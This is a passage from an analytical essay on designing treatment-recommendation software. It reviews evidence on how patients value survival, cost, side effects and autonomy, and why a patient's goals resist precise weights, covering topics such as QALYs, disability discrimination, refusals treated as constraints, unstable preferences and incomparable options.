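### Cost and survival in cervical cancer

*Patient willingness to pay and preference for cervical cancer treatments* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares cost and survival in a study of 106 patients in Xinjiang, in western China. Most had stage III cancer, and many had no income. Each patient made ten choices between three imaginary drugs, which differed in price, insurance coverage, median survival, side effects and improvement in quality of life. The researchers estimated how strongly each feature affected the choices. Dividing a feature's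 effect by the effect of one yuan of cost gives the amount patients would pay for that feature.

| Improvement | Extra out-of-pocket payment patients would accept, yuan per month |
|---|---|
| Median survival of 22 months instead of 10 | 2,163 |
| Severe side effects in 10% of patients instead of 50% | 3,560 |
| Quality of life up by 25 points instead of 5 | 4,504 |

Drug cost accounted for 25.9% of the total importance of the five features, and survival for only 7.9%. Such percentages depend on the range of options in the questionnaire. Survival ranged only from 10 to 22 months, and it would probably have mattered more if some of the drugs had offered five years.

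The figures are also too rough to use directly in software. Patients would pay 2,133 yuan a month to survive 22 months instead of 15, and only 30 yuan a month more to survive 22 instead of 10. That would mean that going from 10 months to 15 is worth just 30 yuan a month to them. More likely, the estimates are imprecise, or patients treated both 10 and 15 months as simply "short".

Another part of the study casts doubt on using a single λ. Zhu and colleagues asked patients what they would pay for ten years in perfect health, and for ten extra years in their current health. The median answers were 67,019 and 31,276 yuan, but the figures per QALY were 48,868 and 3,290 yuan, a nearly fifteenfold difference. Much of this difference arises because the patients' median health utility was already 0.89, so perfect health for ten years adds only about one QALY, whereas ten extra years add about nine.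 People asked to name a price often respond only weakly to the size of what they are buying. Even so, these answers do not fit the net monetary benefit formula, which assumes that every QALY is worth the same amount.

Stamuli, Corry and Foss (2023), in *Patient preferences do matter*, sorted 561 European breast cancer patients into groups by their treatment choices. Cost had no detectable effect in a group containing 38.5% of the patients. Another 15.9% tended to choose the more expensive treatment, perhaps because they took a high price as a sign of quality. Software that learned its weights from the choices of this second group might count a higher cost as a benefit.

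All of these choices were hypothetical. Leick, Shay and colleagues studied real decisions in *Anticipated Out-Of-Pocket Costs and Prostate Cancer Management Among Men With Commercial Insurance* and found no robust link between higher predicted costs and whether men chose immediate treatment. Cost may have mattered little to these insured men, or they may not have known what they would have to pay.

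### Do QALYs disadvantage disabled people?

Putting a price on QALYs can lead a payer to spend less on extending a disabled person's life than a healthy person's, which many disabled people find unacceptable. Suppose a drug would give two people ten more years of life each. One is in full health, and the other has a disability that the drug does not affect and that puts her health utility at 0.6. The first person gains ten QALYs and the second gains six. At $50,000 per QALY, the payer would spend up to $500,000 to extend the first person's life but only $300,000 to extend the second's.

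The National Council on Disability, an independent US agency, raised this problem in a report on insurers' use of QALYs, which it announced in *Federal study finds certain health care cost-effectiveness measures discriminate* (2019). NCIL, a disability rights organisation, says in a resolution against QALYs that Oregon tried to apply them to its public insurance programme in the 1990s, and that federal authorities found the plan violated the Americans with Disabilities Act. More recently, the Inflation Reduction Act barred Medicare, the public insurer for older and disabled Americans, from negotiating drug prices using evidence in a way that treats extending the life of someone who is elderly, disabled or terminally ill as less valuable than extending anyone else's.

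The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), which assesses whether US drug prices are fair, agreed that nobody should use cost-effectiveness analysis to discriminate. But it objected to discarding QALYs, because people need to know whether a treatment improves or harms quality of life. ICER's *Cost-Effectiveness, the QALY, and the evLY* describes its solution, which is to report a second measure, the equal value of life years (evLY), alongside the QALY. The evLY counts every year that a treatment adds to life the same for everybody, and it still counts improvements in quality during the years the patient would have lived anyway. Both people in the example gain ten evLYs.

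The new measure has its own problems because it ignores quality of life during the added years. Suppose one drug adds ten years without pain, another adds ten years and a day in severe pain, and neither changes the years before. The second drug scores higher, although nearly everyone would prefer the first. Lakdawalla and Doctor (2024), in *A principled approach to non-discrimination in cost-effectiveness*, cite a general proof that a ranking based on equal value of life years can place a policy above one that every member of society prefers. They favour GRACE, the risk-adjusted framework mentioned earlier, but acknowledge that it avoids discrimination only under certain conditions.

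The objection applies mainly when somebody compares patients or subtracts a cost. If software ranks two treatments for the same disabled patient, and they differ only in how long she will live, a utility of 0.6 multiplies both totals equally, so their ranking stays the same. Once the software subtracts the payer's cost, the lower utility can turn a recommendation to treat into a recommendation not to.

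### Three meanings of autonomy

The right to refuse treatment is a rule about what others may do to a patient. In most legal systems, a doctor may not treat an adult who understands the decision and says no, even if the patient will die as a result.

The wish for control is a preference about who makes the decision. One patient with cancer of the larynx may want to choose between surgery and radiation herself, and another may want the surgeon to choose. A patient who hands over the decision is still exercising autonomy, so designing software to require her to choose would not respect it.

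Respect for autonomy is also a general value, one of Beauchamp and Childress's four principles. Doctors weigh it against other values when they decide, for example, how hard to press a frightened patient to reconsider, or how much time to spend explaining an unlikely complication.

Patients often do not get the role they want in treatment decisions. *A Survey Study of Patient-Physician Communication and Treatment Decision-Making Preference* (Hanamoto, Iino and colleagues, 2026) covered 220 people in Japan with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that patients usually live with for years. When asked about the start of treatment, 44.5% said they preferred to decide together with their physician, but only 21.8% had done so. Another 27.7% wanted the physician to make the final decision after considering their views. In practice, the largest group, 33.2%, had left everything to the physician.

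Only 23.6% of the patients recalled being asked about their treatment preferences, while 67.5% of the 120 physicians surveyed said they had asked. The physicians were not necessarily treating these patients, so the two groups were not describing the same conversations. Most of the patients were recalling events from at least three years earlier, and all came from a patient advocacy group, whose members may be unusually keen to take part in decisions.

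Software can treat a patient's wish for control over her care much like any other preference. It can prompt her to say what role she wants, and it can give that wish a weight if she would accept a slightly less effective treatment to keep more control.

### Why a refusal may not belong in the sum

Suppose an objective adds points for the benefits of treatment and subtracts 10 points for overriding a refusal. It will then favor overriding the refusal whenever the treatment is worth more than 10 points. Raising the penalty to 50 only raises the threshold to 50. The objective would protect refusals when the treatment does little good, which is when few people would want to override them. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion that would give her 40 more years needs the right to refuse because such a large benefit gives others a strong reason to override her.

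An infinite penalty for giving a treatment the patient has refused does not work either. There is nearly always a tiny chance that a patient has refused a treatment without the record showing it. Multiplying that chance by an infinite penalty gives an infinite expected loss, so the system could almost never recommend treatment.

The alternative is to make a patient's refusal a constraint, which removes the treatment from the list before the system ranks the others. The philosopher Robert Nozick called rules of this kind "side constraints" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The constraint does not oblige a doctor to provide whatever a patient asks for, or stop the software from reporting that the refused treatment offers the best chance of survival.

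Lost decision-making capacity is the most common difficulty. A delirious man with pneumonia may pull out his drip and shout that he wants no antibiotics. Defenders of the constraint can reply that the right belongs to people who can understand and weigh the decision, which he currently cannot do. But capacity comes in degrees, so someone has to decide how much is enough. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued for a stricter test when a refusal is more dangerous to the patient. If they are right, whether a refusal counts depends partly on how much the treatment would help, so applying the constraint still involves weighing benefit against autonomy.

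Emergencies are easier if the patient is unconscious and nobody knows her wishes, because there is no refusal to override and doctors can presume that she would want to live. The constraint still applies if she refused in advance. In the Canadian case *Malette v. Shulman*, a doctor gave blood to an unconscious woman after a car crash, although she carried a signed card refusing transfusions as a Jehovah's Witness. He believed the transfusion was necessary to save her life, but the courts held him liable for battery and awarded her $20,000.

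Danger to others is the hardest case for the constraint. A man with infectious tuberculosis may understand his illness and still refuse both treatment and isolation. Many countries allow officials to isolate him, though these countries are often more reluctant to allow forced treatment. A defender of the constraint can say that the right to refuse never included a right to infect other people. But officials would not confine someone over a one-in-a-million risk of infection, so they must be weighing the danger against his freedom.

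People who would rather weigh autonomy say that these exceptions support their view, and that a penalty of 10 points was too low. Suppose the points are QALYs. No treatment can give one patient much more than 100, so a penalty of 200 would protect every refusal that affects only the patient, while preventing an outbreak that would cause the loss of 500 QALYs could still justify overriding a refusal. This shows that a finite weight can behave exactly like a constraint in ordinary care.

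Weighting autonomy this way has trouble with benefits to third parties, however. If a woman's rare blood could save ten people, each of whom would gain 30 QALYs, the total of 300 would exceed the penalty of 200 and the system would take her blood by force. Most people would reject that. A defender of weights could count the harm a person threatens to cause and ignore the help she declines to give, but then the woman is protected by a rule about which benefits may count rather than by the penalty.

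Both views usually lead to the same design for software that recommends treatments for a patient's own illness. If a patient with capacity has refused a treatment, the software should not rank it among the options. The two views can still differ on borderline capacity and risks to other people. A developer who builds in a fixed penalty for those cases decides in advance what clinicians and courts normally decide one patient at a time.

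## How much do patients differ, and why?

A developer could give every patient the same weights if patients broadly agreed, and on the simplest question they do. In *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients*, Fried and colleagues (2002) surveyed 226 people aged 60 or over whose life expectancy was limited by cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers asked them whether they would accept various treatments if the alternative was death. When a treatment was easy to bear and would restore their current health, 98.7% said yes.

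Opinions divided when treatment was more burdensome or survival meant impairment. Of the people who accepted the easy treatment, 11.2% would refuse one that gave the same result but involved a longer hospital stay, more tests and more invasive procedures. If they would survive with severe functional impairment, 74.4% would refuse treatment, and 88.8% would refuse if they would survive with cognitive impairment. Judging treatment only by survival would overlook these refusals, but a rule against treatment whenever severe functional impairment was certain would fail the roughly one in four who would still accept it.

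Fried and colleagues also varied the chance of a bad outcome. Fewer people accepted treatment as that chance rose, and a risk of impairment deterred more of them than a risk of death. This makes sense if many of them considered impairment worse than death. They were going to die without treatment, so the risk that treatment would kill them gave them little reason to refuse it.

Between July 2015 and March 2016, Rubin, Buehler and Halpern asked 180 seriously ill patients in a Philadelphia hospital to compare various conditions with death on a five-point scale. According to HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients*, 68.9% rated incontinence of bladder and bowel as equal to or worse than death, 67.2% said the same of needing a breathing tube to live, and 53.9% of needing care around the clock. But more than 70% thought life in a wheelchair was somewhat or much better than death.

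In CHIBE's *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, a post from a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, Rubin warns against taking these ratings literally. Each question named a single problem, which encourages people to overlook the rest of life. Patients may also have pictured different things, since incontinence can be an isolated nuisance or part of a general decline. Most of them did not have the conditions they were rating, and people often adapt to things they once thought intolerable. The survey is better evidence that patients disagree than that most would prefer death to incontinence.

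How a person dies can matter separately from the health states that come before. In a 2020 study summarised by NEJM Clinician, Rubin and colleagues asked 180 seriously ill hospital patients to imagine they had at most five years to live, and to say how much of that time they would give up to avoid dying in intensive care. Of these patients, 58% already knew intensive care from at least one earlier stay.

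The QALY formula can turn a strong but understandable preference of this kind into a utility that nobody would use for a health state. Suppose a woman expects to live five more years, healthy until a last month in intensive care, and would give up a year of life to avoid that month. She values 59 healthy months plus the month in intensive care the same as 48 healthy months, so the utility of that last month must be −11.

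### Averages that fit few patients

*SUPPORT*, a large American study of seriously ill hospital patients, measured time trade-off utilities for 1,438 people whose overall chance of dying within six months was about 50%. *Health values of the seriously ill* reports a mean of 0.73, which means that on average these patients considered a year in their current health equal to 8.8 months in excellent health. But 34.8% would not give up any time for excellent health, and another 9.0% would have accepted two weeks or less in excellent health instead of the year.

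If a treatment would restore these patients to excellent health but shorten their lives from 12 months to ten, software using the mean would recommend it, because ten months is more than the 8.8 they would accept on average. More than a third of the patients would refuse it. If the treatment left them only six months, the software would advise against it, even for patients who would accept two weeks.

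Heart failure patients were even more clearly divided. NEJM Clinician describes a study in which 404 hospital patients answered time trade-off questions that started from two years in their current health. Half would not trade any survival time for better health, while 28% were at the opposite end of the range, so an average falls between the two groups.

*Understanding what matters to metastatic castration‐resistant prostate cancer (mCRPC) patients* reports a survey of 160 Americans with advanced prostate cancer. On average, they would give up 4.6 months of survival to go from severe fatigue to none, and 6.4 months to reduce the risk of needing radiation for bone pain from 50% to 20%. Researchers often report such averages in a form that looks ready for software to use, but some of these patients would not compromise at all on whatever mattered most to them, so no such exchange rate exists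 for them.

### Traders and refusers in multiple myeloma

Patients with multiple myeloma, the blood cancer in the Japanese survey described earlier, often take maintenance drugs for years, with side effects such as fatigue and nerve damage. CAR-T therapy is a newer option in which a laboratory alters a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer. Most of its risks fall in the first few months, and some patients then go for years without treatment. Doctors already use it after other treatments have failed, and researchers are testing it in newly diagnosed patients.

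Sutphin, LeBlanc and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care*, studied how 176 patients from an American cancer registry would weigh early danger against later benefit. Each patient made eight choices between imaginary treatments, labelled only A and B, which differed in four ways:

- The time until the cancer returned was three, five or ten years.
- Side effects put no, minor or moderate limits on daily activities.
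- The chance of a ten-day hospital stay for severe complications ranged from 0 to 20%.
- The chance that the treatment would kill the patient within three months ranged from 0 to 10%.

The researchers included risks of death higher than those of any real early treatment to find the point at which patients would refuse. Most of the patients had already started treatment, many before CAR-T was available, so the patients chose for an imaginary friend of the same sex and about the same age who had just been diagnosed.

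A statistical model then grouped patients who made similar choices. The largest group, 65% of the sample, traded benefits against risks. These patients would accept up to an 8% risk of death from treatment in exchange for two more years before relapse, with minor limits on activities, if there was no risk of the hospital stay. If the risk of the hospital stay was 20%, they would accept at most a 3.6% risk of death.

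The 8% comes from scores that the model assigns to each feature of a treatment. For this group, going five years before a relapse instead of three adds 1.86 to the score. Raising the risk of death from 0% to 5% subtracts 0.94, and raising it from 5% to 10% subtracts another 1.39. The two extra years therefore offset the first five percentage points of risk and about two-thirds of the next five. The second increase in risk lowers the score about 50% more than the first, so even this group does not give every percentage point of risk the same weight.

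Another 28% chose only on the basis of the risk of dying from treatment, and none of the benefits on offer persuaded them to accept a higher risk. The remaining 7% made choices that looked random, and patients who had misunderstood more of the survey's instructions were more likely to be in this group. Patients in this group may still have had preferences that the survey did not detect.

If we leave out the random answers and average the two limits, 8% for the traders and zero for the refusers, we get an acceptable risk of about 5.6%. In the model, no patient in either group has a limit near this. Software using it would reject a treatment that offered the two extra years at a 7% risk of death, although the traders would want it. It would recommend the same benefit at a 3% risk, which the refusers would turn down.

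The sizes of the two groups are less certain than their existence. In an earlier version of the model, with two groups and no restrictions, 53% of patients appeared to care only about the risk of dying from treatment. Sutphin and colleagues built the final model so that its second group gave no weight to anything else, so the finding that these patients refuse any trade-off is partly an assumption. Only ten patients chose the lower risk of death in all eight questions. The researchers also could not rule out that some patients looked only at that risk to save effort.

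The sample is also limited, because only 17% of the people invited opened the survey and two-thirds of those who completed it had a four-year degree. Janssen, a drug company with a CAR-T treatment for myeloma, funded the work. Still, the model placed 86% of patients in one of the three groups with at least 80% probability, so the groups do not seem to be an arbitrary division of a continuous range.

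### What predicts a patient's weights?

Patients disagree partly because they feel differently about immediate risk. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery could offer better five-year survival than radiation, but it carried a risk of death from the operation. The patients were very reluctant to take that risk. When the researchers combined the patients' attitudes with the survival figures, radiation appeared to be the better treatment for several of them.

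Other people prefer a gamble. *Rethinking the value of survival*, from the USC Schaeffer Center, describes a survey in which 52.7% of respondents chose an option that offered hope instead of one with less uncertainty and higher average survival. These respondents departed from risk neutrality in the opposite direction from the lung cancer patients, so a developer could not account for both groups by making the QALY formula more cautious.

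In the myeloma study, older patients were more likely to be refusers. By the model's estimates, being ten years older multiplied the odds of being a refuser rather than a trader by about 3.6. Patients without a four-year degree were also more likely to be refusers. Sutphin and colleagues suggest that younger patients may see more to gain from a long remission, and that some less educated patients may have simplified the task.

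But age is an unreliable guide to what a particular patient wants. *Age-Related Differences in Care Preferences, Treatment Decisions, and Clinical Outcomes*, another analysis from *SUPPORT*, found that older patients wanted less aggressive care on average, but many still wanted resuscitation and life-extending treatment, and their families and clinicians underestimated this. Decisions to withhold life-sustaining treatment were also more common for older patients, even after adjusting for severity of illness and patients' preferences. Software that inferred preferences from age could easily underestimate older patients' desire for treatment too.

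Preferences also vary with family circumstances and religious belief. In *Population Preferences for Treatments When Critically Ill*, Anstey, Mitchell and colleagues asked 984 Australians whether they would continue intensive care given various chances of pain, disability and dependence on others. People who were very religious, were younger or had children under five were more likely to say they would continue. The prospect of needing help with personal care or moving into a care home did most to make people choose to stop.

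The Australians Peasgood and colleagues interviewed gave reasons that fit this pattern. Some wanted more time with loved ones, some believed that life has value in itself, and others hoped to live long enough for a medical breakthrough. But concern for family can also count against a longer life. Several of the Australians worried about being a burden, and in interviews with 29 seriously ill older adults, burdening loved ones was one of the most common features of states worse than death (SAGE Palliative Medicine, 2022). So the fact that a patient has children is not enough to determine whether the software should give survival more or less weight.

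There is little evidence on money as a reason to give up life. Essel, Akweongo and colleagues (2025), in *It Is Better For Me To Die Than To Be Disgraced*, interviewed 28 people in Ghana about states worse than death. One reason they gave for preferring death was to spare themselves and their families the financial burden. A study this small can show that some people have this reason, but not how common it is or whether it would be weaker in a country with better insurance.

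Where people live and what support they expect also seem to matter. In *Does context matter?*, members of the public in three countries valued the same set of health states. Irish respondents considered 5.3% of the states worse than death, compared with 12.2% for British and 15.5% for Australian respondents. When the researchers added that the person had three months to live and limited support, the figures rose to 14.7%, 24.6% and 32.5%. Utilities from a survey that did not mention dying may therefore be a poor guide for dying patients.

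Several plausible predictors of patients' preferences did not predict them. In Fried and colleagues' study, answers did not differ between patients with cancer, heart failure and lung disease. In the myeloma study, traders and refusers did not differ in previous relapse or transplant, race, number of other illnesses or time since diagnosis, though with 176 patients the study could have missed moderate effects. These findings are still discouraging for developers, because a hospital record usually contains the diagnosis and treatment history but not how the patient feels about an immediate risk of death.

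### Do healthy volunteers answer like patients?

None of the 37 volunteers in the 1981 study by McNeil and colleagues had cancer. In a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* the following year, critics called this a serious flaw that prevented McNeil and colleagues from generalising to people with the disease. They argued that someone with cancer of the larynx is likely to be anxious or depressed, and that this will affect the decision.

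Later evidence from patients partly answers the objection. *Impact of a laryngectomy on quality of life* (1997) used the time trade-off with 46 patients who had already had a laryngectomy. About 20% would have accepted a shorter life to keep their voice or their earlier quality of life, close to the 20% of volunteers for whom radiation was the better choice. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the two studies used different questions. The patients had also survived the operation and had time to adjust to the result, so they were not facing the choice either.

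In other cases, patients and healthy people clearly differ. Krammer and Heinzerling asked melanoma patients, healthy people and health care providers to choose between 16 weeks of life with moderate side effects and eight weeks with mild ones. Among the patients, 44% preferred the longer life, compared with 26% of the healthy people and 17% of the providers. The patient group was small, but the result suggests that an objective based on healthy people's answers could undervalue extra weeks for someone who has few left.

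Illness explains only part of this gap. Patients who did well on a treatment may come to favour it, partly because people like to think they chose correctly. A patient's answers can also change as the illness progresses. Experience therefore corrects some mistakes about what an illness is like, but it may not always make a preference more accurate.

### Patients and clinicians

In the 1997 study, six of the 13 health care providers asked (46%) believed that their patients would accept a shorter life to keep the larynx and their quality of life. This is hard to compare with the 20% of patients who would do so, because each provider had to give a single answer for patients who differ. But if only one patient in five would make the trade, "no" is the better answer, and nearly half the providers got it wrong. Such providers might steer patients towards saving the larynx when most would put survival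 first.

*Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviews 37 studies that compared the two groups. It concludes that patients care more about health benefits and the process of treatment, such as how often they need an infusion, while physicians care more about side effects.

Support for these conclusions is uneven. When patients and physicians ranked a side effect differently, physicians ranked it higher in 25 of 38 cases. For features of the treatment process, patients gave the higher rank in 11 of 16. For health benefits, the figure was only 11 of 20, about what chance would produce. The review also reverses Krammer and Heinzerling's result, reporting that 83% of physicians chose the longer life. The correct figure, 17%, fits the review's conclusion better.

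Individual studies in the review also disagree about whether patients and doctors differ. In one on rectal cancer, patients would give up 34% of their remaining life to avoid an operation that removes the rectum, while doctors would give up 14%. In a study of lung cancer, patients and doctors wanted exactly the same benefit before they would accept chemotherapy.

Patients also seem to disagree with each other more than physicians do. In one study from the review, Vaz-Luis and colleagues asked 456 breast cancer patients and 175 physicians whether various gains in survival would make six months of chemotherapy worthwhile.

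| Gain in survival | Physicians who thought it worthwhile | Patients who thought it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% | 42% |
| 2 months | 37% | 57% |
| 6 months | 86% | 79% |
| 9 months | 93% | 87% |
| 12 months | 97% | 93% |
| 24 months | 97% | 96% |

More patients than physicians would have chemotherapy to live one extra month, but more patients would also refuse it for nine extra months. Gandhi and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern when they asked how much hormone treatment for breast cancer would have to improve survival to justify taking it for five years. Of the physicians, 82.5% gave answers from 1% to 5%, compared with 26% of the patients. Another 30% of patients would accept less than 1%, and 17% wanted more than 20%.

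The average patient's weights may be fairly close to the average doctor's. If so, replacing doctors' weights with patients' average weights would hardly change the software's recommendations. Patients at either extreme would still get the wrong advice.

### Physicians' beliefs and regional spending

Doctors also disagree about what treatments achieve, and this disagreement can affect care more than patients' wishes do. Medicare spending per person is nearly twice as high in some parts of the United States as in others, even after adjusting for prices. Cutler, Skinner and colleagues investigated why in *Physician Beliefs and Patient Preferences* (2019), using surveys of doctors and Medicare patients in 74 regions.

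The doctors read descriptions of patients and reported what they would do. One patient was 85, had severe heart failure with symptoms even at rest, was already on the maximum medication and was not a candidate for a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart. Cutler and colleagues argue, based on the guidelines, that every doctor should usually discuss palliative care, which aims at comfort, with such a patient. Only 44% of cardiologists and 47% of primary care doctors said they would do so most of the time or always.

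Cutler and colleagues called doctors "cowboys" if they consistently recommended more intensive care than guidelines supported, and "comforters" if they consistently recommended palliative care for the very ill. The shares of cowboys and comforters in a region, together with how often its doctors scheduled follow-up visits, explained about 60% of the regional variation in end-of-life spending. They estimate that doctors' beliefs without clinical support account for 35% of Medicare's end-of-life spending and 12% of its spending on heart attack patients.

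Patients' preferences explained much less. The patient survey asked, for instance, whether people would want a respirator to live for another week or month, or drugs that eased their symptoms but might shorten their lives. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that they may have measured these preferences less accurately than doctors' beliefs, because each doctor treats many patients and the survey reached only about 20 patients per region. But they found no strong link even in regions with larger samples.

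Patients may still differ in what they want, despite this result. If every region had the same mix of people who want every available treatment and people who would rather be left alone, preferences would explain none of the difference between regions, however much they mattered to each patient. An earlier study that linked the survey to individual medical claims found that people's stated preferences predicted the care they sought.

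The result makes it risky to infer how patients weigh their goals from the treatment they received. In a region with many "cowboy" doctors, the records might show many 85-year-olds with end-stage heart failure going into intensive care. A developer who read those records as evidence of what the patients wanted could be measuring their doctors' beliefs instead.

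## Why can a patient's goals not be fully written down?

If treatment records mostly reveal what doctors believe, a developer could instead ask each patient about her goals and write down the answers. A patient can record that she refuses blood transfusions, or that she would rather die at home. But a complete record would have to cover every situation that might arise, and there are at least five obstacles to that. Some come from how patients are asked, and better questions might remove them. Others arise because the patient may not yet have the preference that the developer wants to record.

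### The wording of the question

McNeil, Pauker and Sox (1982) asked 238 outpatients with chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read the probability of living and others the probability of dying. The two versions were equivalent, since a 90% chance of surviving an operation is a 10% chance of dying from it. In all three groups, those who read the probability of living found surgery substantially more attractive.

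A likely explanation is that surgery carries an immediate risk of death, and figures about dying draw attention to that risk. The wording also affects physicians, so a doctor who reviews a patient's answer may be no less sensitive to it than the patient.

Surgery also became more attractive when the researchers named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the chances of surviving for various periods. These results are weaker evidence of inconsistency, because people who receive different information can reasonably choose differently. Naming a treatment adds information, while giving only an average life expectancy leaves out the risk of early death that the separate chances include.

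McNeil and colleagues suggested that awareness of these effects could reduce bias. An interviewer can present both wordings, and many patients will presumably settle on one answer once they see that the figures are the same. But some may still lean towards surgery under one wording and radiation under the other, and there is no neutral wording that would show which they prefer. Wording affects numerical answers too. In the survey by Craig and colleagues, the value of a longer life depended on whether the questions gave life spans in days or years.

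### Preferences over time

*Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviewed 25 studies in which researchers asked a total of 5,711 patients at least twice about their goals or the treatment they wanted. In ten of the studies, at least half of the patients changed their answers.

The review probably overstates how often people change their minds. It counted a patient's preferences as unstable after a single change, and it used the highest figure when a study reported several. Studies that asked more often also had more chances to find a change. Among the better studies, each extra round of questions was associated with an increase of about seven percentage points in the share of patients who changed their minds.

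Suppose a patient has a settled preference but gives the opposite answer one time in ten, perhaps because she is tired or mishears the question. If researchers ask her twice, there is an 18% chance that her answers differ. If they ask her seven times, the most in any of these studies, there is a 52% chance that she changes her answer at least once.

Murali and colleagues found no link between instability and length of follow-up, which also suggests that much of the change is fluctuation rather than steady drift. But that analysis included only 15 studies, so they could easily have missed a link.

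Some changes in patients' goals have recognisable causes. In one study, patients who had recently been in hospital were more likely to switch to wanting to die at home. In another, patients who felt hopeless tended to give more weight to quality of life and less to living longer. Heart failure patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards aggressive treatment. A developer would probably want to keep a change that came from learning what hospital is like and discard one that came from a misunderstanding, but a list of patients' answers doesn't record the reason for a change.

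Patients may also judge a disability differently once they have adapted to it. A man may write that life in a wheelchair would be worthless, and find a year after a spinal injury that he enjoys it. He may have predicted his feelings badly, in which case his later answer corrects the earlier one. Or he may now want different things from life. Someone then has to decide which set of aims should count, and cannot do so from his answers alone.

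Evidence is mixed on whether people's broad values are steadier than their views on particular treatments. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail people with a median age of 84 for six months. Most of them (68% to 89%) consistently rated five of six aims as important, including comfort, independence and support for those close to them. Only 32% to 43% rated the sixth aim, extending life, as important. However, Murali and colleagues found that broad goals changed about as often as preferences for specific treatments.

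Stable ratings can also fail to show how a patient weighs her goals against each other. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, a survey of 810 family practice patients, the median rating was 10 out of 10 for being comfortable, having more time with family and not having a prolonged death. A patient who gives all three the maximum has not said whether she would accept a painful month in order to spend it with her family.

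### Comfort first, but resuscitation too

Wong, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *Value Placed on Comfort vs Life Prolongation*, asked 933 American dialysis patients what they would want if they became very sick and could not speak for themselves. About 48% chose care that relieves pain and discomfort, even if it meant a shorter life. Another 19% chose care that extends life, even with more pain, and 32% were unsure.

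Yet 78% of the patients who put comfort first said they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if their heart stopped, and 52% would want a ventilator. CPR often fails in people on dialysis. *Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Preferences of People Receiving Dialysis* (Bernacki, Engelberg and colleagues, 2020), which analyses the same survey, cites evidence that fewer than a quarter of patients whose hearts stop during dialysis survive to leave hospital, and only 8% to 15% live for more than a year.

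Software that inferred "no CPR" from "comfort first" would contradict the stated wishes of more than three-quarters of these patients. Their two answers can be consistent because the questions described different situations. The comfort question was about a future in which the patient was very sick, while the CPR question was about what she would want if she had to decide "right now". More than half of the comfort-first patients rated their current health as good or better. Such a patient could want resuscitation this year and comfort in her last weeks. Wong and colleagues also acknowledge that their either-or question left no room for people who value both equally.

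If "comfort first" applies only beyond some stage of illness, as this defence of the patients implies, the developer also has to record that stage, and the survey had no question about it. The patients' later treatment would not have revealed it either. Among those who died and had full insurance records, 23.5% of the comfort-first patients had an intensive procedure in their last month, compared with 26.1% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

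### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

Suppose a patient understands her options, her answers do not depend on the wording, and she is not about to change her mind. Some philosophers think that there may still be no fact about which option is best for her, even though the options are not equally good. Their main argument is the small-improvement argument. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017), mentions a patient who must choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. Imagine that a new drug could shorten the severe pain to six days. The argument then goes as follows:

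1. The patient judges that neither the week of severe pain nor the year of headaches is better than the other.
2. Six days of severe pain are better than a week of it.
3. Six days of severe pain are still not better than the year of headaches. She is as torn as she was before.
4. If the week and the year were equally bad, anything better than the week would also be better than the year. Six days would then be better than the year, which contradicts step 3. So the week and the year are not equally bad.
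5. The week is therefore neither better than the year, nor worse, nor equal to it.

Joseph Raz applied the same reasoning in 1986 to a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Making the legal career slightly better would not settle the choice, though it would if the two careers were exactly equal.

Health utilities cannot represent such a case, because two numbers are either equal or one of them is larger. The problem could arise in an ordinary standard gamble. The woman in the earlier example, who could not choose at an 85% chance of success, might also have been unable to choose at 80% or 90%, even though a 90% chance is better than an 80% one. Her answers would then support only a range of utilities, and the interviewer who recorded 0.85 would have been more precise than her answers justified.

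The usual objection is that one option is better for the patient but she cannot tell which, so she should say "I don't know" at steps 1 and 3 instead of "neither". Chang replies that people have authority over some judgments, such as whether apple pie or lemon sorbet tastes better to them right now. Someone who has just tasted both has the information she needs, but she may still find that neither tastes better, even after she adds whipped cream to the pie.

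This reply is more convincing for desserts than for pain. The diner has tasted both options, while the patient has to predict a year of headaches and could be quite wrong about how she will feel in the eighth month. The objection therefore has force in medicine, but it does not show that better information would always produce a ranking.

Other critics blame vagueness. "Better" may have borderline cases, just as "bald" does, and counting hairs won't settle whether a borderline man is bald. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue in *The case for comparability* that, because of how comparative words work, one of any two such options must be at least as good as the other. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) rejects some of their arguments. Chang instead holds that the options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

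The dispute affects what a clinician should do next. If the patient is uncertain, more information or a short trial of one option may reveal what she prefers. If the options are on a par, further questions may only push her into making up a number. *Comparativism and the Grounds for Person-Centered Care and Shared Decision Making* (2017) argues that often no treatment is at least as good as every other, and that involving the patient makes a rational choice possible in such cases. On either view, the developer has no precise weight to write down beforehand.

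### States the patient has never lived in

Decision analysis needs a value for every possible outcome. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that people cannot assign a value to some experiences by imagining what they would be like. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person can find out what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what the person is like, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. Paul's main example is having a first child, which for most people is both.

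Intensive care seems to be another example. For *Intensive care decision‐making, survival and dying well*, Donaldson, Keywood and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 former patients, most of them emergency admissions, and many described the experience as transformative. Of the 25 who completed a questionnaire about their memories, 19 recalled hallucinations and 13 recalled pain. One patient had believed that her husband had driven her to Canada and abandoned her, and she stayed angry with him for six months after waking up.

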